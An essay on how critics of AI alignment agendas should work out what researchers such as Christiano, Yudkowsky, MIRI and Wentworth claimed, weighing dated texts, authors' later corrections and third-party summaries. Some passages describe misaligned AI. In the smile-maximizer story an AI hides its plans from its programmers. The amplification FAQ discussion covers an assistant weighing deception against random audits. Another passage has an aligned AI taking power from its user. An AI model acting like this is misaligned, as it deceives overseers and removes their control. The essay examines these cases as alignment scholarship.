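In a draft of *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen attributed to Christiano an April 2018 intuition that a corrigible AI must be intent aligned but an intent-aligned AI needn't be corrigible. Christiano commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)."

The intuition is that corrigibility implies intent alignment, but not the reverse. Nguyen supports it with a passage by Christiano about an AI that effectively optimizes someone's long-term values. Such an AI would probably take power away from that person in the short term, to expand faster and keep them safer. This AI is aligned but not corrigible, so it shows that intent alignment doesn't imply corrigibility. It is irrelevant to whether corrigibility implies intent alignment, which is the part Christiano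 disowned. That part looks doubtful, at least if "corrigible" has MIRI's narrower meaning, because an AI could always let people correct it or switch it off and spend the rest of its time on a project nobody asked for.

Christiano's note settles what he believed when he wrote it, since nobody is better placed to know and he had no obvious reason to mislead Nguyen. But the note can't settle what he said in 2018, because he doesn't remember. Somebody would have to find the sentence, and it isn't in the passage Nguyen quotes.

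The note also helps show whether the agenda needs the claim, which matters more to a critic. Christiano thought the implication wasn't very important in either direction, and gave a short argument to use instead. If people want their AI to be corrigible, an intent-aligned AI will try to be. If being corrigible is easy, it will probably succeed. And corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome. Anyone can check for themselves that none of these steps uses C ⇒ A, so refuting the 2018 claim would leave the argument intact.

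Authors have authority over what they believe now, but they can't change what they said earlier. If a critic in 2018 found C ⇒ A in Christiano's writing and argued against it, the criticism was fair at the time, and Christiano's later change of mind doesn't make it a misreading.

### Skinner on what authors meant

Historians have argued about a similar problem for decades. In his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner argued that a description of what a writer meant is wrong if the writer could never have come to accept it. He was criticizing historians who credited earlier writers with positions in debates that hadn't started yet. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a 14th-century writer whom some commentators had praised or blamed for his views on the separation of powers, a doctrine that became important in the 18th century.

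The veto depends only on what the writer could have accepted with the concepts available at the time, which may differ from what they remember years later. Skinner also allowed that an observer can sometimes explain a person's behaviour more fully or convincingly than that person can.

The philosopher Richard Rorty replied in 1984 that the rule is right for working out what Aristotle would have told his contemporaries, but that readers also want to know whether Aristotle was right. For that, they can restate his views in modern terms and imagine how he would answer after catching up on the last two thousand years. Rorty saw nothing wrong with this, as long as readers know which of the two they are doing.

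Critics of alignment agendas usually want to know whether the agenda is right. An argument can have a consequence that its author never noticed and would have rejected, and the author may be committed to it even while truthfully denying having meant it. Unlike historians, critics of living authors can ask them what they meant. But a living author has a reputation to protect and may remember the past in a flattering way.

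### What did MIRI claim about human values?

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument, had earlier tried to hold MIRI to its old texts. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that the language model GPT-4 should make MIRI's leading figures more optimistic. Barnett thought MIRI had considered it hard both to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get an AI to care about maximizing it. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, so specifying the function now looked easier than MIRI had expected.

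Barnett said repeatedly that he wasn't accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs would fail to understand human values. An AI that understands them might still lie or stay silent. A solution to the specification problem would be a function that people can consult.

Part of the argument that followed concerned Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, someone with a wish-granting machine wants to save their mother from a burning building. They wish for her to be far from the building's centre, and the machine throws her out. Barnett took the moral to be that it's hard to get all of a person's judgements into a wish. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as evidence that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity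 of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that would capture them. That complexity affects what someone has to get an AI to want, not what the AI can predict.

Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was about him, but he replied, and the two of them had the same dispute as Skinner and Rorty. Barnett said the essay portrayed a problem of "outer alignment", which means choosing the right objective rather than getting the AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky objected that someone else had coined the term years later, and that he didn't divide the problem that way. Barnett answered that he was only using it to describe a problem clearly present in the essay. He said he was responding to what Yudkowsky had written, not to what was in Yudkowsky's head, "which is unknowable to me".

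By Skinner's rule, Yudkowsky is right that he wasn't making a claim about outer alignment in 2007. Barnett can still use the later term to examine the argument, as Rorty would allow. But Barnett gives up too quickly on intentions, because an author's other writings from the same period are good evidence of them. His conclusion also depends on how Yudkowsky divided the problem. If Yudkowsky never thought the difficulty came in two separable parts, progress on one of Barnett's parts needn't make Yudkowsky more optimistic about the whole.

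An onlooker pointed out that Barnett was disputing a larger argument that the essay was meant to support, not the essay's own point. He was mainly addressing the version MIRI held around 2016 and 2017, which might differ from Yudkowsky's 2007 version.

The essay can't show which larger argument that was. Another commenter described two that fit it equally well. On one reading, complex values are harder to point an AI at, so aligning it takes more work. A function that people can consult would then help a lot, because they could point the AI at the function. On the other reading, nobody knows how to steer an AI's values towards anything specific, and an AI that gets its values without steering is unlikely to end up with complicated ones. Suppose a set of values takes N bits to write down, and chance picks one string of that length. The probability of getting the right one is

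1/2ᴺ

which is already about one in a million when N is 20. Having the right string on file doesn't improve these odds if nobody can put it into the AI. But as someone else noticed, the odds are hopeless even for fairly simple values, so complexity isn't doing much work in this version.

### The texts each side used

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the most useful reply to Barnett. He recognised that if people suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of rewriting history, hearing them insist "no really, we used to believe X!" wouldn't be very convincing. So he went through Barnett's quotations one by one and put them back in context.

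Barnett had cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky imagines programmers building an AI to produce smiles. The AI offers to inject people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. As the AI becomes smarter, it realizes they wouldn't like its next plan either and hides the plan from them. Barnett saw this as a story about a badly specified goal. Bensinger pointed out that the AI speaks English and knows what the programmers want, so its understanding isn't the problem. Both descriptions are accurate, since the programmers chose a bad goal and the AI understood what they wanted.

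Barnett also quoted a sentence from Soares's paper on value learning: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Bensinger supplied the sentences after it, in which Soares worries about an AI whose picture of a person changes from a simple set of preferences to a collection of cells and atoms. Soares was thinking of programmers who have to find the person's preferences inside the AI's model of the world, connect them to the AI's goals, and keep the connection intact as the model changes, and asking GPT-4 an ethical question does none of these things.

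Both sides quoted the same passage from MIRI's technical agenda. In it, MIRI compares AI to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Bensinger reads this as MIRI saying early on that an AI could understand its makers' goals without sharing them. But MIRI goes on to call it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, and proposes that AI systems learn them from data. This is close to the specification problem Barnett had in mind.

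When Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem, Barnett quoted a page from around 2017 on Arbital, a site that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment. The page is Barnett's strongest text, and it is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's answer. It describes "the central problem of value identification" as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the page, having this function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts.

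Arbital's function must meet a much higher standard than Barnett's. It must capture human values completely, from a purely physical description, and a superintelligence will rely on it. Barnett asked only for the judgement of an ordinary person, and thought a higher standard would be unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays. But Bensinger had good reason to want the higher standard, because goals that look fine when an AI pursues them weakly tend to fail when it pursues them very hard. GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday questions don't test for this failure.

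The old texts therefore support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specifying human values as a difficult problem in its own right. They also support MIRI's insistence that it never expected advanced AIs to be too stupid to understand people. They don't show that GPT-4 had nearly solved the problem MIRI described.

Bensinger could also supply information that the texts couldn't. MIRI had reluctantly adopted "value specification" in 2014 as a name for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once someone could get an AI to reliably maximize diamonds. He admitted that MIRI's use of the term had probably been "needlessly confusing". He also said he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. An insider's testimony is most valuable on points like these, especially when it goes against the insider's interests.

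Quotations can mislead too. In 2010, someone commented that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett cited this as some evidence that Yudkowsky once saw an AI's failure to understand human concepts as a major part of the problem. But another reader looked up the original conversation and found that it was about how soon AI would go from understanding English to controlling the Earth, and had nothing in particular to do with alignment.

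One reader went further than Barnett in dismissing Yudkowsky's account of his own writing. This reader argued that somebody who read Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 knows what is in them better than somebody who read them in 2008, presumably including Yudkowsky. The reader insisted that the wish essay was a parable about AI whatever Yudkowsky now said, and invoked "Death of the Author", Roland Barthes's idea that writers don't control what their texts mean. The point about memory is good. But if readers are free to find their own meaning in a parable, they can't then treat that meaning as a prediction that Yudkowsky got wrong.

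A year later, Barnett still stood by *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* but thought he had worded it carelessly and that people had misread him in a predictable direction. He also regretted answering MIRI in its own terms. His critique and Yudkowsky's essay now both open with a note from the author about what he isn't claiming.

Rohin Shah avoided most of this trouble in an earlier series of posts on value learning. He linked to Yudkowsky's writings as the best explanation of the view he was arguing against, without saying that Yudkowsky held it. He did think Yudkowsky held it, but his criticism didn't depend on that.

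### When an agenda has several spokespeople

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) has several proponents who can reasonably claim to explain it. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an account of why MIRI considered HRAD so important. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case, and had talked to MIRI many times. But these versions didn't seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and the staff found them neither clear nor persuasive. Dewey fell back on a simpler one:

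1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore start by finding such a description.

Soares, who was then running MIRI, called this a decent summary but changed the third step. He expected any large program to have plenty of trivial flaws, and didn't think an advanced AI had to be free of bugs. He worried that some decisions that look small early in the design make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a decision the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still causing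 security holes decades later. Soares also thought a serious flaw would most likely result in an AI that didn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that nobody would release it.

A critic who had read only Dewey's version of the case for MIRI's research could object that large programs work well enough despite thousands of bugs, and Soares would agree. Dewey also said the case was about avoiding problems nobody had foreseen. Soares put less weight on that, because MIRI chose its research problems largely to help with many kinds of failure it could already foresee.

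Even with Soares's changes, this was only one of the cases for HRAD. Issa Rice went through the public debate and found, in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), that it wasn't even clear what people were disagreeing about. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later separated four arguments:

| Argument | Claim | What would count against it |
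|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | HRAD research teaches people something useful for AI safety, even if other research is better | It speeds up dangerous AI by more than it helps safety |
| Deconfusion | People can't align advanced AI while they are so confused about agents and reasoning, and HRAD makes them less confused | Other research would do this better, or an imprecise theory is too far removed from real systems to help |
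| Precise specification | Researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Good reasoning is too messy for such a theory, or nobody could apply the theory to practical AI |
| Prediction | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | No theory covers arbitrary agents, or having one wouldn't be enough to align them |

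Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse. Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, so that they could build that system. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every AI system, including those that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands. A commenter on Rice's post thought this was too ambitious, citing a computer science theorem (named after a different Rice) that no general procedure can determine what arbitrary programs will do.

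Different people made these arguments. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, defended decision theory as incidentally useful, although years earlier he had stopped working on it partly because he feared it would advance AI capabilities. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Abram Demski made something like the deconfusion argument. Demski also expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he didn't necessarily say he was working on that. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to think MIRI relied on it. Wentworth made it, but he didn't work at MIRI.

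Rice combined the three stronger arguments into one condition. HRAD is the top priority if

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

where A means that research on making machine learning safe isn't promising, and B means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AI. C means that researchers can find a precise theory, D that people can use it to align AI, and E that researchers can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

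Suppose a critic shows that good reasoning is inherently messy. That would rule out C and probably E, but B could still be true. Demski had already written that he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on the foundations of agency because he was still confused, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while people were that confused. The critic would have undermined his expectation that people will eventually build agents from the ground up, but not the reason he gave for doing the work. In a comment on Rice's post, one critic of HRAD admitted to having attacked something the researchers' case didn't depend on a couple of times, and explained that when a position isn't clearly stated, you have to work out what it is before you can rebut it.

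The list may also be incomplete. Another commenter argued that HRAD could be the best thing to work on now because few other people are doing it and it is likely to still be missing when mainstream researchers are ready to build advanced AI. This would make HRAD a priority even if it were only one of several things that a safe AI needs.

So the question "What is MIRI's case for HRAD?" may not have a single answer. Soares could say why MIRI as an organisation funded the work, but he couldn't make Demski's reasons match his own. When Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, took questions from the public in November 2019, he said that his answers would be his own views and not MIRI's, and that he generally wouldn't check them with anyone else there. He described the session as candid and informal, not "polished or definitive". He also couldn't answer many questions about his technical work, because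 MIRI wasn't disclosing it. His answers are good evidence of what one person doing the work thought, but anyone who quotes them as MIRI's position ignores his disclaimer.

### The version most readers know

Readers often learn an agenda from a one-sentence definition by someone other than the person who proposed it. A researcher on an agent foundations fellowship used such a definition to criticise Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis. According to the definition, the hypothesis is that we should expect "a wide variety of cognitive systems" to converge on using certain abstractions. The researcher thought this was false, and that when systems do converge, it is almost entirely because they are similar.

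The critic's main example is a game on a six-by-six board of pixels. Two programs, A and B, can see the whole board and turn pixels black or white. They are identical except for how they score, and neither has room for a separate rule for every pixel. Program A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Program B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the four-by-four square inside it. The critic expects A to learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to learn "rim" and "middle", because their goals differ even though their world, senses and memory are the same. If defenders reply that the hypothesis only covers systems that also have similar goals, the critic warns that they are getting close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

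The replies disagreed about what the hypothesis was. One defender said that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that highly capable agents need nearly all of them while weaker agents use only some. On this view, an agent could manage without them only with an enormous amount of computing power or data. Another defender thought the important claims were about how information is spread through the world, more than about convergence between minds. Somebody else suggested putting both programs on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict what it would do.

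The critic had noticed before that people would readily agree that many systems don't share abstractions, then turn to another part of the hypothesis without counting this as evidence against it. The critic suggested dropping the hypothesis's name and discussing what everyone thought was true about the world, and asked one defender what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Wentworth's own writing supports the critic's reading of the hypothesis. In 2021, when he introduced a project to test it, he wrote that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" would learn approximately the same high-level concepts. Convergence is also the first of the three claims he listed on AXRP, and the 2023 summary and critique by Jenner and colleagues includes a similar statement. The popular definition therefore matches Wentworth's on the disputed point. Defenders who treat convergence as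 a side issue may have a better hypothesis, but it differs slightly from the one he announced.

The game is weaker evidence against Wentworth's reasons for expecting convergence. He thinks natural concepts come from information that still matters far from its source. The board in the game starts out random, so presumably you can't predict one pixel from another, and there is no such information to find. A fairer test would put objects on the board, each made of pixels that move and change together, and check whether programs with different goals still learned to recognise the objects.

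But the game does challenge the idea that natural concepts form a discrete set. A board of 36 pixels has 2³⁶ possible regions, or about 69 billion, and a suitable scoring rule could make any of them useful. If being useful to some agent is enough to make a concept natural, they all qualify, and the hypothesis rules out nothing. A defender of the hypothesis has to say what else makes a concept natural.

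Popular versions aren't always this accurate. Many people believe MIRI argued that AI would be dangerous because it wouldn't understand human values, but Barnett and Bensinger both say it didn't. A popular version can be worth refuting even if no proponent holds it, because a claim that many people repeat is influential. But the critic should say whose version it is, and check it against something the originator wrote before attributing it to them.

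### Which authority for which question?

To find out what somebody claimed in the past, it is best to start with a dated text and enough of the surrounding passage to show what it was about. The author's later explanation is useful where the text uses a term without defining it, as MIRI did with "value specification". That explanation deserves more weight if the author can support it with something written at the time, as Bensinger did. An author's plain denial is weak evidence against a clear quotation, especially when it comes seventeen years later.

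The people doing the current work know best what it assumes, though each can speak only for themselves. When critics judge that work, Christiano's note should therefore take precedence over the 2018 intuition, and current researchers should usually have more authority than an originator who has moved on. It would be unfair to make those researchers defend a claim they have dropped. Critics can still track how often the claims have changed and why, since an agenda that drops a central claim after every good objection is weaker than one that drops it because of new results.

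Someone deciding what to fund needs to know what the money will pay for, so the recipients' account of their work matters more than the originator's or the public's. But no one's authority settles whether the work is worth funding, and a funder may be able to decide that without settling which interpretation is right. For example, all three of the stronger cases for HRAD depend on the claim that research on making machine learning safe isn't promising. Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, especially training AI systems to reason as people do, looked more promising than HRAD. He put the chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help at about 20% if people did little other alignment research, and at about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives.

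Dewey could reach those numbers without knowing whether MIRI's researchers were relying on B, on C and D together, or on E. If he had thought that becoming less confused was worth funding but that a precise theory of rationality was unattainable, he would have had to ask the particular researchers who would get the money which of the two they were working on.

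## Do summaries and FAQs written by other people help?

Most people who want to know what an agenda claims read a summary by someone who has compared texts from different dates or questioned the researchers. How far they can trust the summary depends a lot on whether the agenda's originator checked it and what changed as a result. For four summaries, enough of this information is public to judge.

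### What the originators corrected

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) answers common questions about iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's agenda. Zhu had been very confused about the agenda, talked to other people with similar confusions, and went back to Christiano many times. Christiano asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. According to a note near the top of the final version, Christiano has no major disagreements with it and endorses it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have expressed many small points differently.

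Zhu added this note after publishing, apparently because Yudkowsky was reluctant to argue at length until he knew whether Christiano agreed with the FAQ. Christiano was answering comments on the same page, so he could easily have objected if Zhu had overstated his endorsement.

The FAQ clears up the misreading that had taken so much of Yudkowsky's effort that March. Many people thought Christiano's scheme consisted only of running an assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating. Zhu explains that imitation mainly gets the new assistant started. Most of the safety is supposed to come from a stronger overseer, which rewards the assistant for actions it approves of and questions it about its reasons. Thorough questioning takes a lot of effort, so the overseer does it at random and punishes any deception very harshly.

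To put invented numbers on this, suppose the overseer audits 1% of decisions and never misses a deception. If getting away with one gains the assistant g and getting caught costs it P, then deception doesn't pay when

0.01P > 0.99g

so the punishment has to be more than 99 times the gain. If the audits miss half of all deceptions, it has to be more than 199 times the gain. A critic who understands this much can go straight to the weak point, which is whether the overseer can recognize deception at all.

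One reader later wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made the whole agenda make sense, and a major reason they came to work on it. This is good evidence that the FAQ is accurate, because someone who works on the agenda is likely to find out if the FAQ misled them.

Chi Nguyen, by contrast, left the mistakes in. Nguyen spent about four weeks on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* in the summer of 2019, with no background in machine learning or AI safety, and published it a year later without updating it. Christiano had read the first third to half, and Nguyen quoted his comments beside the relevant passages. Nguyen had also tried to be "wrong rather than vague", which gave Christiano definite statements to respond to.

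Anyone can therefore count the corrections. The text contains 18 comments from Christiano, one of which makes two separate points, so there are 19 remarks to sort:

| Kind of remark | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 10 | Nguyen thought the repeated cycle could take anywhere from seconds to millennia. Christiano said it takes exactly as long as training the AI. |
| Refinement | 6 | Nguyen said an AI must be reasonably competent to be safe. Christiano added that this also depends on how people use it. |
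| Qualified agreement | 3 | Christiano called a statement about self-improving AI accurate, but said that safety researchers usually use the term differently. |

Sorting the remarks takes some judgement. For example, Christiano's advice to discuss safety before power could count as a correction or a refinement. But even if two or three remarks were reclassified, about half would still be corrections. Reviewers mostly comment when they see a problem, so this doesn't mean that half the text was wrong.

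Some of Christiano's corrections would matter a lot to a critic. Nguyen wrote that the goal of the agenda was an AI that doesn't make catastrophic mistakes. Christiano replied that the agenda was only meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions. A critic who relied on Nguyen's sentence could describe a well-meaning AI that causes a disaster through incompetence, and think this refuted the agenda. Nguyen also presented the agenda as a safe version of self-play, in which an AI improves by playing against itself. Christiano said it wasn't particularly related to self-play, and that he wanted to compete with deep learning in general.

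The person who promoted Nguyen's post on LessWrong found it more useful than a fully correct version, because the contrast between Nguyen's interpretation and Christiano's replies made the correct interpretation easier to find. Zhu's FAQ lacks this advantage. It doesn't list the serious errors in the earlier drafts, so a reader who is making one of them may not notice.

### The part Christiano didn't read

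Christiano's last comment comes roughly 40% of the way through Nguyen's text. If the rest needs corrections at the same rate, it needs about 15 more (10 × 60/40). This estimate is crude because the later part is more technical, which makes mistakes more likely, but also relies more on other people's published objections, which Nguyen could look up.

Nguyen also repeats an idea Christiano had objected to, which is more direct evidence of trouble. In the part Christiano read, Nguyen suggests having an AI carry out the amplification and distillation steps (in distillation, a new AI learns from the amplified group). Christiano replied that this was a bit confusing, because both steps are just programs that call on the current AI, and nobody needs an AI to run them. Nguyen hadn't revised the text, and well after the last comment, in the part Christiano never saw, Nguyen says that a competitive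 system will probably need to carry out both steps on itself autonomously.

Nguyen warned readers that Christiano's comments didn't imply he endorsed any of the document, especially the second half, and repeated in the discussion that Christiano had read only part of it. When someone later asked what Christiano currently thought about corrigibility, Nguyen suggested that readers could maybe assume he endorsed the passages he had reviewed but not commented on. The original warning is safer, because a busy reviewer may not comment on a sentence if it's right, if it's only slightly wrong, or if the correction would take too long to explain.

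### A summary before and after checking

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 to summarize new research each week, and the EA Forum reports that it had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. He tried to get corrections before publication, after someone told him they would be more inclined to comment on his summaries if they could still change them. He posted some planned summaries under the work they described, including Nguyen's, and emailed others to the people whose work they covered.

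In November 2021, he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a summary of their debate about advanced AI. The emails are public, so readers can compare the draft with the version in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022):

| Draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | Yudkowsky's "argument in this dialogue" |
| We should expect a catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals that AI plans aim at | Yudkowsky doesn't divide up the possible solutions like this | We should expect a catastrophe "by default" |
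| Ngo thinks people might save the world with "narrow" AI | Ngo also meant some fairly general systems | Ngo thinks people might do it with AI that lacks world-destroying intelligence and agency |
| Narrow AI could save the world but can't destroy it | Ngo thinks plenty of people would use it in ways that could destroy the world | Shah removed this |
| Yudkowsky thinks it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people | Yudkowsky finds this "just not plausible" | Yudkowsky thinks any AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous |

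The last change matters most. In the draft, Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks narrow AI probably won't become good enough at alignment research. A critic could answer this by pointing to a narrow system that does the research well. In the published version, he thinks a system this capable would be dangerous however it worked, so the same evidence wouldn't answer him. Shah knew the subject well and had spent a long time on the debate, but he still nearly published a version that would have led critics to argue against the wrong claim.

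Checking didn't fix everything. After Yudkowsky objected to the phrase about constraining goals, Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence, which said that the process that selects capable AI systems "does not constrain the goals" of their plans. The published version still contains that sentence. The newsletter also names Shah as the summarizer without mentioning that Ngo and Yudkowsky had seen a draft, so subscribers had no way of knowing that the check had improved the summary unless they found the emails.

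### Natural abstractions in nine claims

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner describe Wentworth's agenda in detail before they criticize it. They met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him, sent him a draft, and kept their own opinions for the final part. Wentworth usually splits his hypothesis into three claims, but they found nine:

| Claim | Illustration |
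|---|---|
| 0. The universe allows good summaries | You can predict what a computer will do without tracking its electrons |
| 1a. Most minds choose from the same small set of abstractions | Some minds track a gear's speed and others its temperature, but none track the exact motion of one atom |
| 1b. The set is roughly discrete | Speed and temperature belong to it, but arbitrary mixtures of them don't |
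| 1c. General minds can learn all of it | Someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples |
| 1d. Humans and machine learning models both use it | The chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use |
| 2a. Natural abstractions come from information that many parts of a system carry | You can work out a gear's speed from any small patch of it |
| 2b. Certain mathematical definitions capture this information | One definition keeps whatever survives when you repeatedly redraw parts of the system at random |
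| 2c. Most information isn't like this | You can't work out one atom's velocity from a distant patch |
| 2d. Distance, noise and chaos explain why | The effects of a cat's individual hairs fade before they reach a fleeing mouse |

Claim 1b is easy to overlook, and it isn't among Wentworth's usual three claims. Suppose a mind could just as naturally track ωᵃTᵇ for any numbers a and b, where ω is the gear's speed and T is its temperature. There would then be endlessly many slightly different gear concepts, and two minds could learn different ones from the same gear.

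A numbered list also makes it easier to notice when people are arguing about different things. In the dispute over the pixel game, the critic attacked claim 1a, while one defender thought the claims in the second group about how information spreads were more important.

The list doesn't remove all the vagueness. One commenter asked which "cognitive systems" the hypothesis covers, and complained that if two of them don't share an abstraction, a defender can reply that the claim is only about most systems. Lang, Chan and Jenner had already said that the class of systems wasn't clear yet. Wentworth's best guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which isn't precise enough to settle many cases. Summarizers can identify exactly what an idea leaves undefined, but defining it takes further research.

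### Which claims had proofs?

Lang, Chan and Jenner wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched, though some technical conditions in one of them still needed work. The simpler one, the Telephone theorem, is about a message that passes along a chain, as in the children's game. If M₁ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth player hears, the information they share can only fall or stay the same:

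I(M₁; M₂) ≥ I(M₁; M₃) ≥ I(M₁; M₄) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must level off. What remains is the information that survives over long distances, and Wentworth wants natural abstractions to consist of that information.

But the theorem doesn't show that what survives is small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, all of it survives, even if it's as long as an encyclopedia. If each player instead gets a yes-or-no message wrong one time in ten, the message is right only about 55% of the time after ten players, and in the end nothing survives. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system affect each other only through a fairly small summary, and an agenda about concepts needs that summary to be small.

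The second theorem assumes that a small summary exists, so it doesn't fill this gap. It shows that, given such a summary, most of the system follows a mathematically convenient kind of probability distribution. The three found only rough proof sketches for the claims about information that many parts carry. They concluded that people should judge most of the nine claims by examples and experiments rather than by the theorems.

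Another gap is that the theory measures how much information two minds share, but not how they store it. Suppose one mind stores a fact as X and another stores it as f(X), where f is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. By the theory's measure, they have the same information. But the first mind could never make sense of what the second stores, so this kind of sharing wouldn't help people understand an AI.

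Wentworth said he totally agreed about this gap and that it was the main thing he had worked on for the past month. He also accepted the criticism about infinite limits and most of the criticism about missing support. He disagreed about the choice of variables and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Lang, Chan and Jenner thought researchers could often work out what a part of a network represents by tracing how the network computes that part from its inputs. Wentworth replied that this had worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as ones that detect edges in images, and Jenner agreed on that point.

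The summary also made some of Wentworth's private views public. His 2022 plan mentioned a proof that would have connected the second theorem to the rest of the theory. He told Lang, Chan and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the statement it was meant to prove was false. A critic who relied on the 2022 plan would have treated that statement as proved. Wentworth was also less confident in claim 2b than in most of the others.

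Soares had tried to review the same work on his own and found one of the same gaps: he couldn't see how a theorem about infinitely many variables could tell him anything about windows, when the world has only finitely many. He had questioned Wentworth during a journey of about 36 hours but still couldn't understand the technical details well enough to finish the review. He published his notes anyway, and said the account by Lang, Chan and Jenner was better overall. Two separate attempts found this gap, which is some evidence that it lies in the theory and isn't just a misunderstanding by one set of readers.

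### What does an endorsement cover?

Readers can't tell from an endorsement of a whole document how closely the originator agrees with any one sentence. Zhu and Nguyen disagree about HCH, an idealized picture that Christiano uses to think about amplification. In HCH, which stands for "human consulting HCH", a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Zhu tells readers to picture AI assistants inside an HCH instead of humans. Nguyen explains it with copies of a woman called Rosa, and says HCH differs from any real AI system because it is about humans.

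Christiano endorsed Zhu's account and didn't review this part of Nguyen's, so Zhu's looks like the safer choice. But this could be one of the many small points in Zhu's account that Christiano would have put differently, and the name fits Nguyen's version better. One reader had thought that HCH differed from ordinary amplification precisely because it used copies of the human, and was confused to learn from the FAQ that it didn't. A critic could settle this only by asking Christiano.

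The same problem affects Zhu's arguments. Christiano thinks that most people above some threshold of intelligence could eventually work out anything, given enough time. To make this seem less strange, Zhu imagines someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic and takes 2,000 years to prove Fermat's last theorem. If every drop of 20 IQ points makes a person 100 times slower, someone with an IQ of 120 needs

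2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years

but gets there. A critic could reasonably say that some people would never get there, because they would forget things or go round in circles. This is a good objection to Zhu's calculation. It's less clear that it's an objection to Christiano, because Zhu introduces the calculation with "I'd claim" and Christiano may have his own reasons for believing in the threshold.

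Zhu also admits to still being confused about in what sense an HCH approves of an agent's thinking, and what that means for the agent's abilities. Christiano could endorse the FAQ without clearing this up. His endorsement also has no bearing on whether the agenda will succeed. The FAQ he approved lists four major open problems and describes the agenda as "not very close" to completion.

Endorsements are more useful when they cover less. Wentworth argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares simplified this to an example with two people and two deals. In the first, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3; in the second, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Both deals together would leave each of them $2 better off, but Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob were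 smart enough, they would accept both deals or agree beforehand to share the gains.

Soares wrote this up as a dialogue and asked Wentworth to comment. Wentworth said he never thought it importantly misrepresented his views. Readers know exactly what he was agreeing to, because there is only one claim and they can check the numbers. Wentworth also seemed to change his mind about the argument once he saw the example, so he could confirm that Soares had described his view correctly even though he may no longer have held it.

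### Summaries go out of date

Nguyen's document left out everything released after September 2019, but Christiano commented on it in the summer of 2020, so the part he reviewed combines a 2019 summary with 2020 corrections. By March 2021, Christiano had moved on to newer methods. Nguyen at least gives the dates. Zhu writes that Christiano "endorses this", in the present tense and without a date, so a new reader could easily take it as his current view.

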